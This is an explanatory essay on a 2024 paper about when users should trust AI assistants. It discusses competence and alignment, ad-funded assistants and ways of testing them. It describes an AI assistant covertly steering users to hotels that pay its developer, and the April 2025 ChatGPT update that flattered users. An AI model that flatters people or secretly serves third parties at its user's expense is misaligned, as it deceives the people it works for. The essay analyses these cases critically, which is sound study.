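# When users should trust AI assistants: the account of Manzini, Keeling and co-authors

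## What the paper asks and what it means by trust

An advanced AI assistant is an AI system with a natural language interface that plans and carries out sequences of actions for a user, in line with the user's expectations. For example, it might organise a birthday party and pay for the venue from the user's bank account. The user then depends on software that few users can inspect and on a developer whose interests may differ from theirs. In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) ask when such trust is justified. They argue that it is justified if the assistant and its developer are both competent (capable of what they are supposed to do) and aligned (in keeping with the user's values and interests). Users need evidence of both from the assistant's design, the developer's practices and outside governance.

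Arianna Manzini, Geoff Keeling, Nahema Marchal, Kevin McKee, Verena Rieser and Iason Gabriel published the paper in June 2024 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Keeling worked at Google Research and the other five at Google DeepMind. Google builds assistants itself, and the authors list its Gemini among the early examples, alongside products from Meta, Microsoft, Inflection and OpenAI. Their statement on their own standpoint covers their cultural and educational backgrounds but not their employer, although their argument depends partly on developers' commercial interests. To their credit, they name profit as a motive that can compete with users' interests, but their affiliation is still worth remembering when they discuss what developers owe.

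The paper is a work of philosophy and contains no experiments. Earlier researchers had studied whether and how people trust digital assistants, but had paid much less attention to whether people should. Manzini and colleagues also had reservations about the experimental literature. Laboratory studies tend to look at a system apart from the company behind it, and some treat trust simply as a driver of adoption, so a developer could use the findings to make people trust a product that does not deserve it. Manzini and colleagues also argued from principles because highly capable assistants did not yet exist, and they called their approach "anticipatory and speculative". Assistants have since come closer to that level of capability. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which shares three of the earlier paper's six authors, describes systems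 that already browse the web and carry out multi-step tasks with limited user input.

An earlier version of the argument appears in the twelfth chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues), a book-length report by 57 authors published in April 2024. Manzini, Keeling, Marchal and Gabriel wrote the chapter, which is about trust. Its aim is "well-calibrated" trust, whereas the later paper's is "justified" trust. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can and will do, and justified when the user has good reasons for it. A user who trusts an assistant to exactly the right degree because she likes its voice is well calibrated by luck, but her trust is not justified. However, *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), a critical review, treats the psychologists' calibrated trust and the philosophers' well-grounded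 trust as the same thing.

A second change matters more for what follows. The chapter defines trust in alignment as trust that an assistant "and/or its developers" have the right motives and commitments towards the user. The paper's conditions for trustworthiness require motives and commitments only from developers, while an assistant just has to fit the user's values and interests.

### Trust, reliance and confidence

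Trust concerns a particular party and a particular task. A patient may trust her surgeon to operate on her knee but not to manage her savings. Her trust is an attitude, and it leaves her vulnerable because she bears the harm if the surgeon is careless. Trustworthiness is a property of the surgeon, who has it if he deserves her trust with regard to that task. A charming surgeon with unsteady hands may win trust he does not deserve, and an excellent one may fail to win any because he is brusque. Manzini and colleagues follow the philosopher Onora O'Neill in seeing the practical difficulty as how to trust those who deserve it and withhold trust from those who do not.

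Reliance requires less than trust. A patient who picks her surgeon by his complication rate, without considering his motives or values, is relying on a prediction from his past performance. She could rely on the hospital's sterilising machine in the same way. Trust adds an expectation about what the surgeon ought to do, and philosophers disagree about the basis of that expectation. Karen Jones bases it on goodwill towards the person who trusts, while Katherine Hawley bases it on a commitment that the trusted person has made and should honour. On either view, a surgeon who operates needlessly for the fee betrays a patient who trusts him, whereas a steriliser that breaks down only disappoints her.

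Now suppose the patient falls ill abroad and goes to a hospital where she knows nobody. She has no basis for judging the staff's motives, but she may still be confident that they will treat her properly, because they are bound by laws, professional norms and certification. The bioethicist Mackenzie Graham calls this "assured reliance". By his reasoning, someone who cannot judge another party's motives should look for guarantees instead of trust, especially when that party may have competing interests.

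That description fits users of AI assistants fairly well. Few of them know anyone at the company that built their assistant, and the company wants things that they do not. Much of what the paper calls justified trust is therefore confidence, in the paper's own terms. Manzini and colleagues come close to saying so when they argue that people need less trust as they gain evidence. They expect documentation to "largely replace" direct trust in developers in some cases. They keep a place for trust because no amount of evidence removes all uncertainty about a complex and autonomous system.

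### What "justified" means

In a long footnote, the authors distinguish two senses of justified trust. Trust is justified in the first sense if the trusted party really is trustworthy, and in the second if the person has good reason, given what she knows, to believe so. A patient who finds an excellent surgeon by consulting a horoscope has justified trust only in the first sense, while a patient deceived by an impostor with expertly forged diplomas has it only in the second. The authors grant that actual trustworthiness is what ultimately matters, but the paper works mainly with the second sense because people have to act on evidence.

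That sense can itself be read in two ways. Good evidence might make trust permissible, or it might make trust obligatory, so that a person who withheld it would be making a mistake. The authors choose the weaker reading, under which a user with solid evidence in favour of an assistant may trust it but makes no mistake if she declines. This is a sensible choice for a paper from a company with products to sell, since the stronger reading would mean that users ought to trust every well-documented assistant.

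The paper uses "justified" trust in two senses. The authors use the factual sense when they state what makes an assistant trustworthy: trust is justified if its object is actually trustworthy. They tie justification to evidence again when they discuss testing, documentation and regulation. What makes an assistant trustworthy is therefore a separate question from how users can find out whether it is, and an assistant could meet every condition for trustworthiness while its users had no way to know.

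### Is trust in a machine a category error?

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to ask when users should trust AI, because a machine is not the kind of thing anyone can trust. In *In AI We Trust*, Ryan (2020) directs this objection at the European Commission's expert group on AI, which wanted the technology itself to be trustworthy, as well as the people and organisations around it. Ryan takes five components of trust from the philosophical literature: the person who trusts is confident that the other will do something, believes the other is competent to do it, is vulnerable to the other's actions, may feel betrayed if the other fails, and holds some view about the other's motivation. AI can satisfy the first three, but not betrayal or motivation, because it has no emotional states and nobody can hold it responsible for what it does. AI does meet the conditions of a "rational" account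 of trust, on which motives do not matter, but Ryan replies that this account describes reliance rather than trust.

Ryan confined his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, and regarded general AI as speculative. His reasons also apply to assistants, since being able to do more kinds of task does not by itself give a system goodwill or make it answerable. He also thought that calling AI trustworthy does practical harm, because it encourages people to treat software as a person and shifts responsibility away from those who make and use it.

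In *Should You Trust Your Voice Assistant?*, Stamatiou and Karakonstantis reached the same conclusion about Siri, Alexa and similar assistants. They begin with a couple who sued Google after its navigation app led them into a dangerous neighbourhood, where attackers injured and robbed them. Users can feel let down by an app in this way, but Stamatiou and Karakonstantis think trust requires a commitment to the user's safety, which an app cannot make. They also draw on Richard Holton's view that trusting someone means treating them as a person who can deserve praise or blame, and being ready to feel betrayed by them.

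Some critics add that users do not need moral trust in a machine. In their view, users are protected by its consistent competence, shown in past cases and likely to hold in others that could arise. These critics would say "reliable" instead of "trustworthy" wherever it would serve, because "trustworthy" suggests a conscience that the system does not have.

Other philosophers keep the word "trust" but analyse it differently. Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, argued that trustworthiness is a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. They hold that an artefact can have a kind of obligation, which comes from what its designers intended it to do and from its history of successful performance. Song, Savulescu and Dunn (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, admire the clarity of this account but doubt that it makes sense of trust in AI, since even a thin notion of obligation seems to presuppose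 more agency than present systems have. The dispute remains open, and *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026), which ties honesty to trust, concludes only that if the obligation account succeeds, AI systems can be honest or dishonest even when nobody treats them as persons.

Manzini and colleagues accept that AI systems lack motives and commitments, and they offer three replies consistent with this. One is that someone who trusts an assistant may be trusting the people who designed it, or the experts who tested it. This is the safest reply, and making it means conceding most of the objection. Even Ryan wants attention on developers, and Stamatiou and Karakonstantis agree that trust in an organisation always refers back to some human agent. But as in the foreign hospital example, a user who knows nothing of the developers' motives can at best have confidence in them.

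Their next reply is that many people know they are dealing with a machine and still experience the relation as one of trust, and that an account that rules this out as confused overlooks a real source of vulnerability. This seems right as a description, but the paper's question is what people ought to do, and having a feeling does not show that the feeling is apt. Ryan had already considered this "quasi trust", a notion he took from the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, and classed it as misplaced trust. The authors themselves put "betrayed" in quotation marks when the betrayer is an assistant, and add in a footnote that AI systems cannot truly betray anyone.

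The remaining reply is new in the paper. The chapter had already used the other two, along with an appeal to everyday language, to defend using "trust" in a broader sense than philosophers do. The authors argue that reliance presupposes regular and predictable behaviour, which AI systems often do not provide. These systems are opaque, learn from data instead of following hand-written rules as older software did, and operate in complicated surroundings. They sometimes depart from the goals of their users and even of their developers. Because uncertainty is intrinsic to trust, the concept can apply to dealings with such systems.

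This inference is too quick. Trust always involves uncertainty, but people also face uncertainty where no trust is involved, as a sailor does with the weather. Nor does reliance require perfect predictability, since people rely every day on things with known failure rates and take precautions in proportion. If a system is too erratic even for that, the natural conclusion is to rely on it less. Manzini, Keeling and co-authors also write in a footnote that uncertainty between people arises because the other person's motives and commitments may not be what one expected, whereas with AI it arises from opacity, complexity, autonomy and the environment. The uncertainty they describe in AI therefore lacks the feature that made uncertainty between people a matter of trust. Stamatiou and Karakonstantis consider much the same facts, including the obscure workings behind a simple interface and the flat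 assertions that give no degree of certainty, and take them to explain why people mistakenly speak of trust.

Part of the reply is sound. An assistant that plans may competently pursue the wrong goal, and doubt about its goal is more like doubt about a person's motives than doubt about the weather. A track record on past tasks may not settle that doubt, which is a good reason to ask about alignment as well as competence, whatever we call the resulting attitude. The 2026 paper makes a stronger argument, because it doesn't treat uncertainty as a substitute for motives. Marchal and colleagues take a functionalist view, on which a system that reliably behaves truthfully and admits the limits of its knowledge does the job of an honest human informant, regardless of its internal states. This would not satisfy Ryan, because a system can do that job and still be answerable to no one.

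### Trust as reliance without monitoring

Ferrario and Loi's *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, published at the same conference in 2022, defines trust differently, as reliance with little or no monitoring, which avoids the dispute over motives. A physician trusts a diagnostic system to the extent that she acts on its output without checking it. This definition separates what people believe about a system from how closely they monitor it, which gives four cases.

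| | Little monitoring | Close monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| **Well-founded belief that the system is trustworthy** | A trained physician who knows its error patterns: "paradigmatic" trust | A careful physician who thinks it useful and still checks: merely "reflective" trust |
| **No such belief** | An enthusiast who goes by colleagues' remarks or a pleasant interface: "simple" or unwarranted trust | A sceptic who has just started and never used it: little or no trust |

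Only the first case is the ideal, and Ferrario and Loi set two requirements for it. The physician's belief must be justified, and the system's actual trustworthiness must cause that belief. The second requirement closes a gap in the scheme of Manzini and colleagues. A patient might trust a surgeon because of diplomas that are forged, when the surgeon happens to be excellent. The patient's evidence supports the trust and the surgeon's skill warrants it, but the diplomas have no connection to that skill.

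The definition suits assistants because people delegate tasks so that they can stop watching them. Researchers can also measure how much a user watches more easily than they can measure beliefs about goodwill. But few people monitor a thermostat, so on this definition they trust it, and the moral difference between trust and reliance disappears. The definition also makes safeguards awkward to describe. An assistant may be wise to pause so that its user can review and authorise its next action, but to the extent that she reviews it, she is not trusting the assistant.

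Ferrario and Loi discuss a version of this problem in medicine, where the public can trust a physician who uses AI because the physician does not trust the AI completely. The user of a personal assistant often has no such intermediary, so she has to do the checking that trust is supposed to spare her.

### Whose concept of trust

All of these distinctions come from Western accounts of trust. Manzini and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that authors with other backgrounds might have made other recommendations. Trust in machines may be no easier to defend in other traditions. Song and colleagues describe the Confucian virtue of *xìn*, which involves keeping one's word and also judging when not to. For example, someone who has promised to help a friend, and then learns that the friend has committed murder, is right to withhold that help. A system would need moral discernment, not just predictable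 performance, to have this virtue.

*Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (Amugongo, Bidwell and Mwatukange, 2025) reports a survey of 157 people from 25 African countries who worked with AI or studied it. The researchers asked them, among other things, to describe briefly what trust meant to them. Respondents used familiar terms such as reliability and transparency, but often alongside honesty, respect and good intentions. Several described trust as mutual, or as something that people earn over time. One wrote of faith that someone will do "their best" even if the outcome disappoints. The researchers connect this with African relational ethics, in which the trusted party is vulnerable too and the person who trusts need not be certain of the other's abilities. The 2024 paper's account fits that idea poorly because it makes competence a condition of justified trust.

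The survey's sample does not represent Africa as a whole. Most respondents had links to two workshops on trust and AI, in Namibia and Ghana, nine in ten had university degrees, and the questionnaire was in English. Jones's account also appeals to goodwill, so such appeals are not peculiar to Africa. One result bears directly on the category-error objection. The question about the meaning of trust did not mention AI, and 99 answers described a person or thing that one might trust. Of these, 48 explicitly allowed for something non-human, with phrases such as "whomever or whatever", and 29 referred only to humans.

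## How to judge whether trust in an assistant is justified

To judge whether her trust is justified, a user first has to name the task. An assistant may compare flight times well but misread visa rules, so she might reasonably let it choose the flight but look up the visa rules herself. The task also determines how easily she would notice a mistake. Manzini and colleagues see a particular danger in high-risk tasks in which the user has no expertise, such as managing her finances, because she may be unable to challenge the assistant's recommendations.

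The user then identifies whom she is trusting. Manzini, Keeling and co-authors treat the assistant and its developer as separate targets of trust, though they admit that this is a simplification, since one company may build a model that another turns into a product. A traveller who lets an assistant choose her hotel is trusting the assistant. If she also gives the developer her passport details, she is trusting it to protect them, and the assistant's good choice of hotel is no evidence that the developer will do so.

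With the task and the party fixed, she can ask about competence and alignment. The authors state four conditions.

| | Competence | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant** | a.1: it has the capabilities to do what it is supposed to do | a.2: it is aligned with users' values and interests |
| **Developer** | b.1: it has the competence to develop assistants with those capabilities | b.2: it has the competence, motives and commitments to develop assistants with that alignment |

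Manzini, Keeling and co-authors hold that an assistant is trustworthy if it meets a.1 and a.2, which is possible only if its developer meets b.1 and b.2. An assistant may be "supposed" to do less than its user expects, since marketing and press coverage can inflate her expectations. Condition b.2 also concerns competence because a developer may sincerely want to serve users but not know how to build a system that does.

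The claim that a trustworthy assistant requires a developer with the right motives is too strong. A company that cares only about revenue might still build an aligned assistant if its customers would otherwise leave, and Manzini, Keeling and co-authors note that developers have a commercial incentive to satisfy users. It is safer to treat the developer's motives as evidence of whether the assistant is aligned. Good motives make alignment more likely and give the user some reason to expect that the assistant will stay aligned after the next update.

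### Alignment as integrity and benevolence

In a footnote, Manzini, Keeling and co-authors tie alignment to a 1995 model of trust by Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, in which people judge one another's trustworthiness by ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability corresponds to competence, and alignment covers benevolence and integrity. Benevolence is the extent to which the other party's intentions and motives match one's own, and integrity is the extent to which that party keeps to principles one finds acceptable.

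Benevolence and integrity can conflict. Suppose an assistant is helping its user sell a used car. Concealing the car's faults from buyers would help her but break principles that most people accept, while insisting on disclosing them would cost her money. Integrity in the model's sense also depends on which principles the user accepts, so a dishonest seller would find nothing wrong with an assistant that conceals the faults.

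The model suits developers better than assistants because assistants have no motives. For an assistant, a.2 can only mean that its behaviour serves the user and stays within principles she accepts. The model's definitions are also about how people perceive the other party, whereas a.2 is about what the assistant is actually like.

### How trust passes from a developer to its assistant

In practice few users check the assistant and its developer separately. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) explains that someone who trusts one party may come to trust another that they see as connected to it. Saffarizadeh, Keil and Maruping (2024) studied this transfer in four randomized experiments, reported in *Relationship Between Trust in the Artificial Intelligence Creator and Trust in Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Trust in the creator carried over to the system more strongly when the creator could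 steer the system, and less strongly when the user could steer it or when it acted more autonomously.

These experiments concern how people do trust, but a careful user should trust in roughly the same way. If a company controls its system closely, the company's character is good evidence about how the system will behave. The evidence is weaker if users can reshape the system or if it acts largely on its own. Close control by a company with bad motives is likewise a reason to distrust its product and avoid it.

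Advanced assistants are hard to judge because they act autonomously and follow their users' instructions, while their developers continue to steer them through training and updates. A good opinion of the developer therefore supports some trust in its assistant, but it is a poor substitute for evidence about the assistant itself.

### Why competence cannot make up for misalignment

Justified trust requires both competence and alignment. The paper's subtitle calls it "a function of competence and alignment", but the paper gives no formula in which more of one makes up for less of the other.

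Some invented numbers show what follows. Suppose a user gives a probability of 0.9 to her assistant's being competent to book her holiday, and 0.8 to its being aligned with her. The probability that both are true depends on how the possible failures overlap. If the assistant would be incompetent only in cases where it was also misaligned, the 0.1 chance of incompetence lies inside the 0.2 chance of misalignment, and both conditions hold with probability 0.8. If the two failures never occur together, they add up to 0.3, which leaves 0.7. In general, with *c* for competence and *a* for alignment:

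max(0, *c* + *a* − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(*c*, *a*)

Better evidence of competence can raise the lower limit but not the upper one. Even if she became certain that the assistant was competent, the probability that it deserved her trust would be exactly 0.8. A developer that advertises its assistant's test scores does not address users' doubts about whose interests the assistant serves. Competence can even make misalignment more harmful, since a capable assistant that favours a hotel chain will steer her to it more effectively than a less capable one.

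It would be a mistake to account for the developer by multiplying again. If she also gave 0.9 to b.1 and 0.8 to b.2, the product of all four numbers would be about 0.52, but this would count the same doubts twice. Her opinion of the developer is already one of her reasons for giving the assistant 0.9 and 0.8. If she learns something bad about the company, she should lower those two figures and multiply them as before. A separate task, such as protecting her passport details, needs a separate check with its own numbers.

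### A medical assistant trained on a lay forum

Manzini and colleagues imagine a medical assistant that its developer fine-tuned (trained further) on posts from a Reddit forum where non-experts discuss medical issues. Its advice sounds convincing but is unsafe, and doctors would not endorse it. They present this as a failure of alignment, because the assistant accidentally departs from its developer's goals.

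It looks at least as much like a failure of competence as of alignment. The assistant is supposed to give sound medical advice and cannot, so it fails a.1. A developer that trains a medical product on such material also gives users good reason to doubt b.1. Machine learning researchers often call a system "misaligned" if it has learned anything other than what its makers intended, and in that usage the two conditions overlap. Justified trust requires both conditions, so trust is misplaced on either description. But the description affects the remedy, because better medical data would help here and a change in the company's motives would not.

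Users can't infer from an assistant's function or the fluency of its answers that it is committed to their health. They may assume that it is when they ask it the questions they would ask a doctor, because doctors have professional duties to their patients.

### A travel assistant that favours companies that have paid

In the paper's other example, a user thinks of her assistant as a trusted friend who books holidays to suit her, but its developer has designed it to favour airlines and hotels that pay to reach her. The assistant and its developer may both be perfectly competent. Making the assistant more capable would not help her, because it fails a.2 by serving someone else at her expense, and its developer fails b.2 in its motives and commitments.

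Lange's *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) places such cases within a scheme from Gabriel and Keeling's *A Matter of Principle?* (2025). The scheme has four parties, which are the AI system, the user, the developer and society. Gabriel and Keeling call it "Type 4" misalignment when a system advances the developer's interests at the user's expense, and they observe that the usual framings of the alignment problem tend to leave this out. A company that asks only whether its system does what the company intended would find nothing wrong with the travel assistant.

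The example was hypothetical in 2024, but real assistants have since begun to show ads. In January 2026 OpenAI announced plans to put ads in ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "we will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you", as The Hans India reported in *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a trial from 9 February for adults in the United States on the free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription. More expensive plans had no ads, and users of the free plan could opt out of ads if they accepted fewer daily messages.

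The business grew quickly. By 21 October, it covered 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that the business's revenue was running at a billion dollars a year at the end of August.

Anthropic kept its assistant Claude free of ads and promoted this in Super Bowl commercials, according to AiNews in *ChatGPT begins testing ads while keeping answers independent and conversations private*. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, tried advertising in 2024 and 2025 but dropped it in February 2026, according to *Do ads influence ChatGPT's answers?*, a page on an anonymous website. Google, which employs all six authors, shows ads in its AI search products, AI Overviews and AI Mode. Southern (2026) reported on how those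 ads are distributed in *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics*.

None of this shows that ChatGPT behaves like the travel assistant. OpenAI labels its advertisements, places them apart from the answer, and chooses them with a system separate from the one that writes replies. A language model interprets the conversation and nominates advertisements that might be suitable. According to EconoTimes, the separation is meant to keep a fault in the advertising service from delaying replies. The separation also gives some support to Altman's promise, but it doesn't show how OpenAI trains the model that answers.

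The promise matters for b.2 because it is a public commitment, and users would have a definite complaint if OpenAI broke it. MediaPost's *Ads Are Coming To, Well, Me With Strict Guardrails, Search-Like Format* also reports that OpenAI ruled out optimising for engagement. But the company now has the competing motive that Manzini, Keeling and co-authors described, and some of its rules have proved easy to change. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four changes to them between March and August. A user planning a holiday can see whether an advertisement has a label, but she cannot tell from one conversation whether payment has affected the answer above it. Outside testers are better placed to find out.

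In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduced a test of "Sponsored Agents", in which a user who clicks on an advertisement can start a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors. She is still inside ChatGPT, so her trust in OpenAI's assistant may easily carry over to an agent that works for, for example, a hotel chain. She should then repeat the check and include the hotel chain among the parties she asks about.

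### The flattering ChatGPT update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it praise users' ideas and endorse their decisions far too readily. The company withdrew the update within days and said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users.

Whether a.1 failed depends on the task. The updated assistant could still correct spelling, but it could not give an honest opinion of a business plan. Whether a.2 failed is hard to judge because many users liked the flattery at the time. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes a system that follows people's instructions or revealed preferences from one that serves their interests or values. The update matched what people rewarded in the moment but worked against their interests, so it could have passed a test of alignment that measured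 only user satisfaction.

Flattery does not by itself show that a developer has bad motives. Lange traces it to two causes. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards answers people rate highly, and people tend to rate agreement highly whatever the company's business model. The other is a business that depends on keeping users' attention. Lange regards reliance on satisfaction ratings as primarily a problem of competence, because ratings measure users' interests imperfectly. It becomes a problem of loyalty if the developer knows that the ratings are misleading and keeps relying on them because correcting for this would reduce engagement.

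On this reading, the update was evidence against the competence that b.2 requires. The quick withdrawal was weak evidence for OpenAI's commitments, because public mockery also gave the company a commercial reason to act. Checks can also go out of date quickly. A user who had examined ChatGPT carefully in March 2025 had good evidence about a system that OpenAI replaced in April.

### When distrust is the mistake

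Users can also trust too little. *Trust in AI* (2024), a review of research, notes that people may trust a system less than its capabilities justify because its documentation is thin or its developer lacks a good reputation, and that they then adopt it less. Manzini and colleagues argue that someone who refuses a trustworthy assistant may miss out on personalised education, higher productivity at work or useful advice, and would lose more if assistants came to control access to healthcare or government benefits. They expect such distrust to be more common among older people and communities that earlier technologies have harmed, so it could widen existing inequalities. This prediction is reasonable, but they do not test it with data.

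Manzini, Keeling and co-authors are less concerned about users who doubt a developer's competence. In a footnote, they describe such doubt as a possible commercial disadvantage for the developer and less morally problematic for the user. This distinction is hard to defend. A pensioner who never applies for a benefit because he thinks the assistant will make mistakes on the form loses as much as one who doesn't apply because he thinks it will act against his interests.

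Underestimating an assistant can also be dangerous. A user who knows an older version and trusts it with very little may take no precautions because she does not realise that an update has enabled it to make payments or imitate her voice on the phone.

Mistaken distrust can also be reasonable. A community that companies have exploited before has evidence against trusting the next one, even if that company happens to be honest. Manzini, Keeling and co-authors read "justified" permissively, which implies that the community's members make no error when they decline to trust. Those members still miss the benefits of a trustworthy assistant, which is a reason to ask the developer for better evidence and to keep essential services available without an assistant.

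### From the conditions to the user's evidence

The four conditions use the factual sense of "justified", although the paper mainly uses the evidence sense. If the travel assistant's buyer has read glowing independent reviews and a clear privacy policy, her trust is justified in the evidence sense but not in the factual sense, because the assistant fails a.2.

Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, avoid the confusion by treating designing trustworthy systems and assessing them accurately as separate aims. The simplest way to fix the 2024 account is similar: keep its conditions for trustworthiness, and count a user's trust as justified if she has good reason to believe that the assistant meets a.1 and a.2.

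She needs good reason to believe that the assistant is both competent and aligned, which is more demanding than having good reason to believe each separately. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that "good reason" means a probability of at least 0.75. Her 0.9 for competence and 0.8 for alignment each meet that threshold, but the probability of both could be as low as 0.7. Manzini, Keeling and co-authors set no threshold, and a sensible one would vary with the task. A probability of 0.7 may be enough for choosing a restaurant but far too low for investing a pension.

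### Whose values count

Condition a.2 requires alignment with users' values and interests, but some users want to do harm. Taken literally, the condition implies that an assistant that helps a swindler write convincing lies is more trustworthy for him than one that refuses. Manzini and colleagues recognize this problem and, in their conclusion, leave open whose values an assistant should follow when a user's own values may harm the user or others.

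Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, in which a system accomplishes its operator's goals, from social alignment, which takes account of the system's effects on wider groups. An assistant that helps a swindler is directly aligned but socially misaligned. The distinction describes the conflict between a user's goals and other people's interests, but it does not settle how far an assistant should favour its user.

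Gabriel and Keeling propose that AI systems should follow principles that come out of fair processes. They argue that neither human intentions nor the common formula "helpful, honest and harmless" gives a system enough guidance when several parties have a stake in what it does. They add that both leave out the need to justify the system's conduct to everyone it affects, in societies where people disagree about what is valuable.

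On this view, a user's wishes are one set of claims among others, and a.2 would require an assistant to serve those wishes as far as fair principles allow. An assistant could then refuse the swindler and still be aligned. But the change would also disadvantage honest users, because their assistant might sometimes side with a stranger against them. They would need to know the limits of its support in advance to judge what they can trust it with.

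The proposal seems less helpful when a user's wishes endanger only herself, such as a request for a dangerously strict diet. A fair process may have no competing claim to weigh, and the conflict is between what she wants and what is good for her. An assistant may fail her interests if it always obeys, or her values if it overrules her, and a.2 mentions both interests and values without ranking them.

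Existing training methods may not supply the kind of principles that Gabriel and Keeling want. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) examines crowdsourcing, reinforcement learning from human feedback and constitutional AI, in which developers train a model to follow written principles. It concludes that none of these methods gives people who reasonably disagree a good reason to accept a system's morally controversial outputs. Saffarizadeh and colleagues recommend that developers stop aligning every system in the same way, since users' goals and values differ. That would suit many users better, but limits that protect other people become more important as assistants fit each user more closely.

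## What to test in the assistant and in its users

The first of the three levels that Manzini and colleagues describe is evidence about the assistant itself. They ask developers to invest in alignment research, evaluate the assistant throughout its development and keep monitoring it after release. This research includes scalable oversight (supervising a system on work people cannot easily check), interpretability (studying what happens inside a model) and work on cause and effect in a system's behaviour.

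Each activity covers something the others miss. Research can give reasons to expect good behaviour in situations nobody has tried. Evaluation shows how one version behaves in the situations its testers thought of. Monitoring catches some of the situations they did not think of, but only after users have run into them.

Manzini and colleagues also want developers to study the assistant's users. They argue that users cannot form justified trust unless developers understand how certain features, long use and inflated advertising lead people to misjudge the assistant. Their examples of such features are believable errors, personalised replies and the label "expert".

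### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a developer tests its travel assistant on 300 steps, such as searching for a flight or entering a passenger's name, and sees no failures. This result puts an upper limit on the failure rate but doesn't prove that it is zero. If each step fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 steps is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which equals 0.05 when *p* is about 0.01. A higher failure rate would make a clean record even less likely, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the assistant fails on at most about 1% of steps.

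A rate of 1% sounds low, but an assistant has to get many steps right in a row. If booking a holiday takes 20 steps, the chance that at least one goes wrong is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

An assistant that completes 300 test steps without an error could therefore still fail in up to 18% of bookings. This is the highest rate that the test does not rule out, and the true rate may be lower.

The calculation assumes that failures are independent, and they may not be. A badly designed airline website might make the assistant fail at every step of one booking without affecting others. With a failure rate of 1% per step, the chance of a flawed booking could be anything from 1%, if every step of a booking fails whenever one does, to 20%, if no booking contains more than one failure. Clustering also makes the 300 steps weaker evidence, because the developer learns less from 20 steps on the same website than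 from 20 steps on different ones.

Testers can avoid much of this problem by counting whole bookings. If the 300 steps made up 15 complete bookings and all 15 were clean, the limit is the same 18%, and the developer doesn't have to assume anything about how failures cluster within a booking. To lower the limit to 1% per booking, the developer would need 299 clean bookings, or about 6,000 steps.

Even that record would be evidence only of the assistant's competence (condition a.1), and only for bookings like those in the test. Success with simple return flights is weak evidence that the assistant can handle a trip through four countries with different visa rules. The test also doesn't measure alignment, because an assistant can pass every step while booking the wrong hotel for its user. Manzini and colleagues leave open how much evaluation is enough to justify trust. The arithmetic suggests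 any standard should apply to whole tasks.

### Testing for a bias towards hotels that pay

Alignment needs a different kind of test. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that testers write 200 hotel requests and submit each one twice, changing only whether a particular hotel pays the developer. The assistant chooses that hotel 120 times when it pays and 90 times when it does not, so payment raises the hotel's share from 45% to 60%.

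Some of the difference could be chance, because an assistant may give different answers to the same request. We can't tell from the two totals how many of the 200 pairs changed. It could be as few as 30, all in favour of the paying hotel, or as many as 190, with 110 in its favour and 80 against. Even if 190 changed, an assistant that ignored payment would produce a gap this large, in either direction, less than 4% of the time. The result is therefore fairly strong evidence that the assistant fails condition a.2, as the travel assistant in the paper does.

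It does not show that users ended up with worse hotels. Payment might only break ties between hotels that suit a user equally well, although one who thinks of the assistant as a friend might still object. To measure the harm, testers would need independent ratings of how well each hotel fits each request.

The result also doesn't show why the bias exists. The developer may have designed it deliberately, which would count against its motives, or the model may have accidentally picked it up from training text that praises "featured" hotels, which would be a reason to doubt the developer's competence. If the test had found no difference, it would have ruled out only this bias. The assistant might still favour expensive hotels, or those owned by the developer's business partners.

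### Why testers must also study users

Neither test shows whether anybody trusts the assistant too much. Two travellers might use the same assistant and face the same risk of a flawed booking. One reads every booking before she pays. The other checks nothing and lets the assistant pay because it chats in a friendly way. Only the second trusts it too much, and testers who looked only at the model would miss this because the model is the same in both cases.

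Manzini and colleagues observed in 2024 that safety evaluations focused on a system's capabilities, training data and outputs, and neglected the harm that can occur when people use it. They recommend behavioural experiments, interviews, surveys and passive monitoring of how users engage with an assistant.

Such studies could also show when human-like behaviour is acceptable. Manzini and colleagues note a broad consensus that AI systems should disclose that they are AI, but they do not want developers to remove every social trait. In their example, an AI tutor is friendly so that young users are more inclined to work with it and improve their calculus. They accept this because it serves the users' own goals and does not mislead them about the tutor's competence or alignment.

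A developer could test that condition by giving a friendly tutor to one group of pupils and a plain one to another, with the same lessons and the same few deliberate errors, and then comparing how much the pupils learn and how often they accept the errors. If the friendly tutor increased both, the developer would have to weigh the extra learning against the extra errors accepted, and the example offers no guidance on how to do that.

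### Measuring trust and measuring trustworthiness

Researchers can measure trust by asking people how far they trust an assistant or by counting how often they follow its advice. The booking and hotel tests measure aspects of the assistant's trustworthiness. A developer needs both kinds of measurement to find out whether users' trust matches the assistant's trustworthiness.

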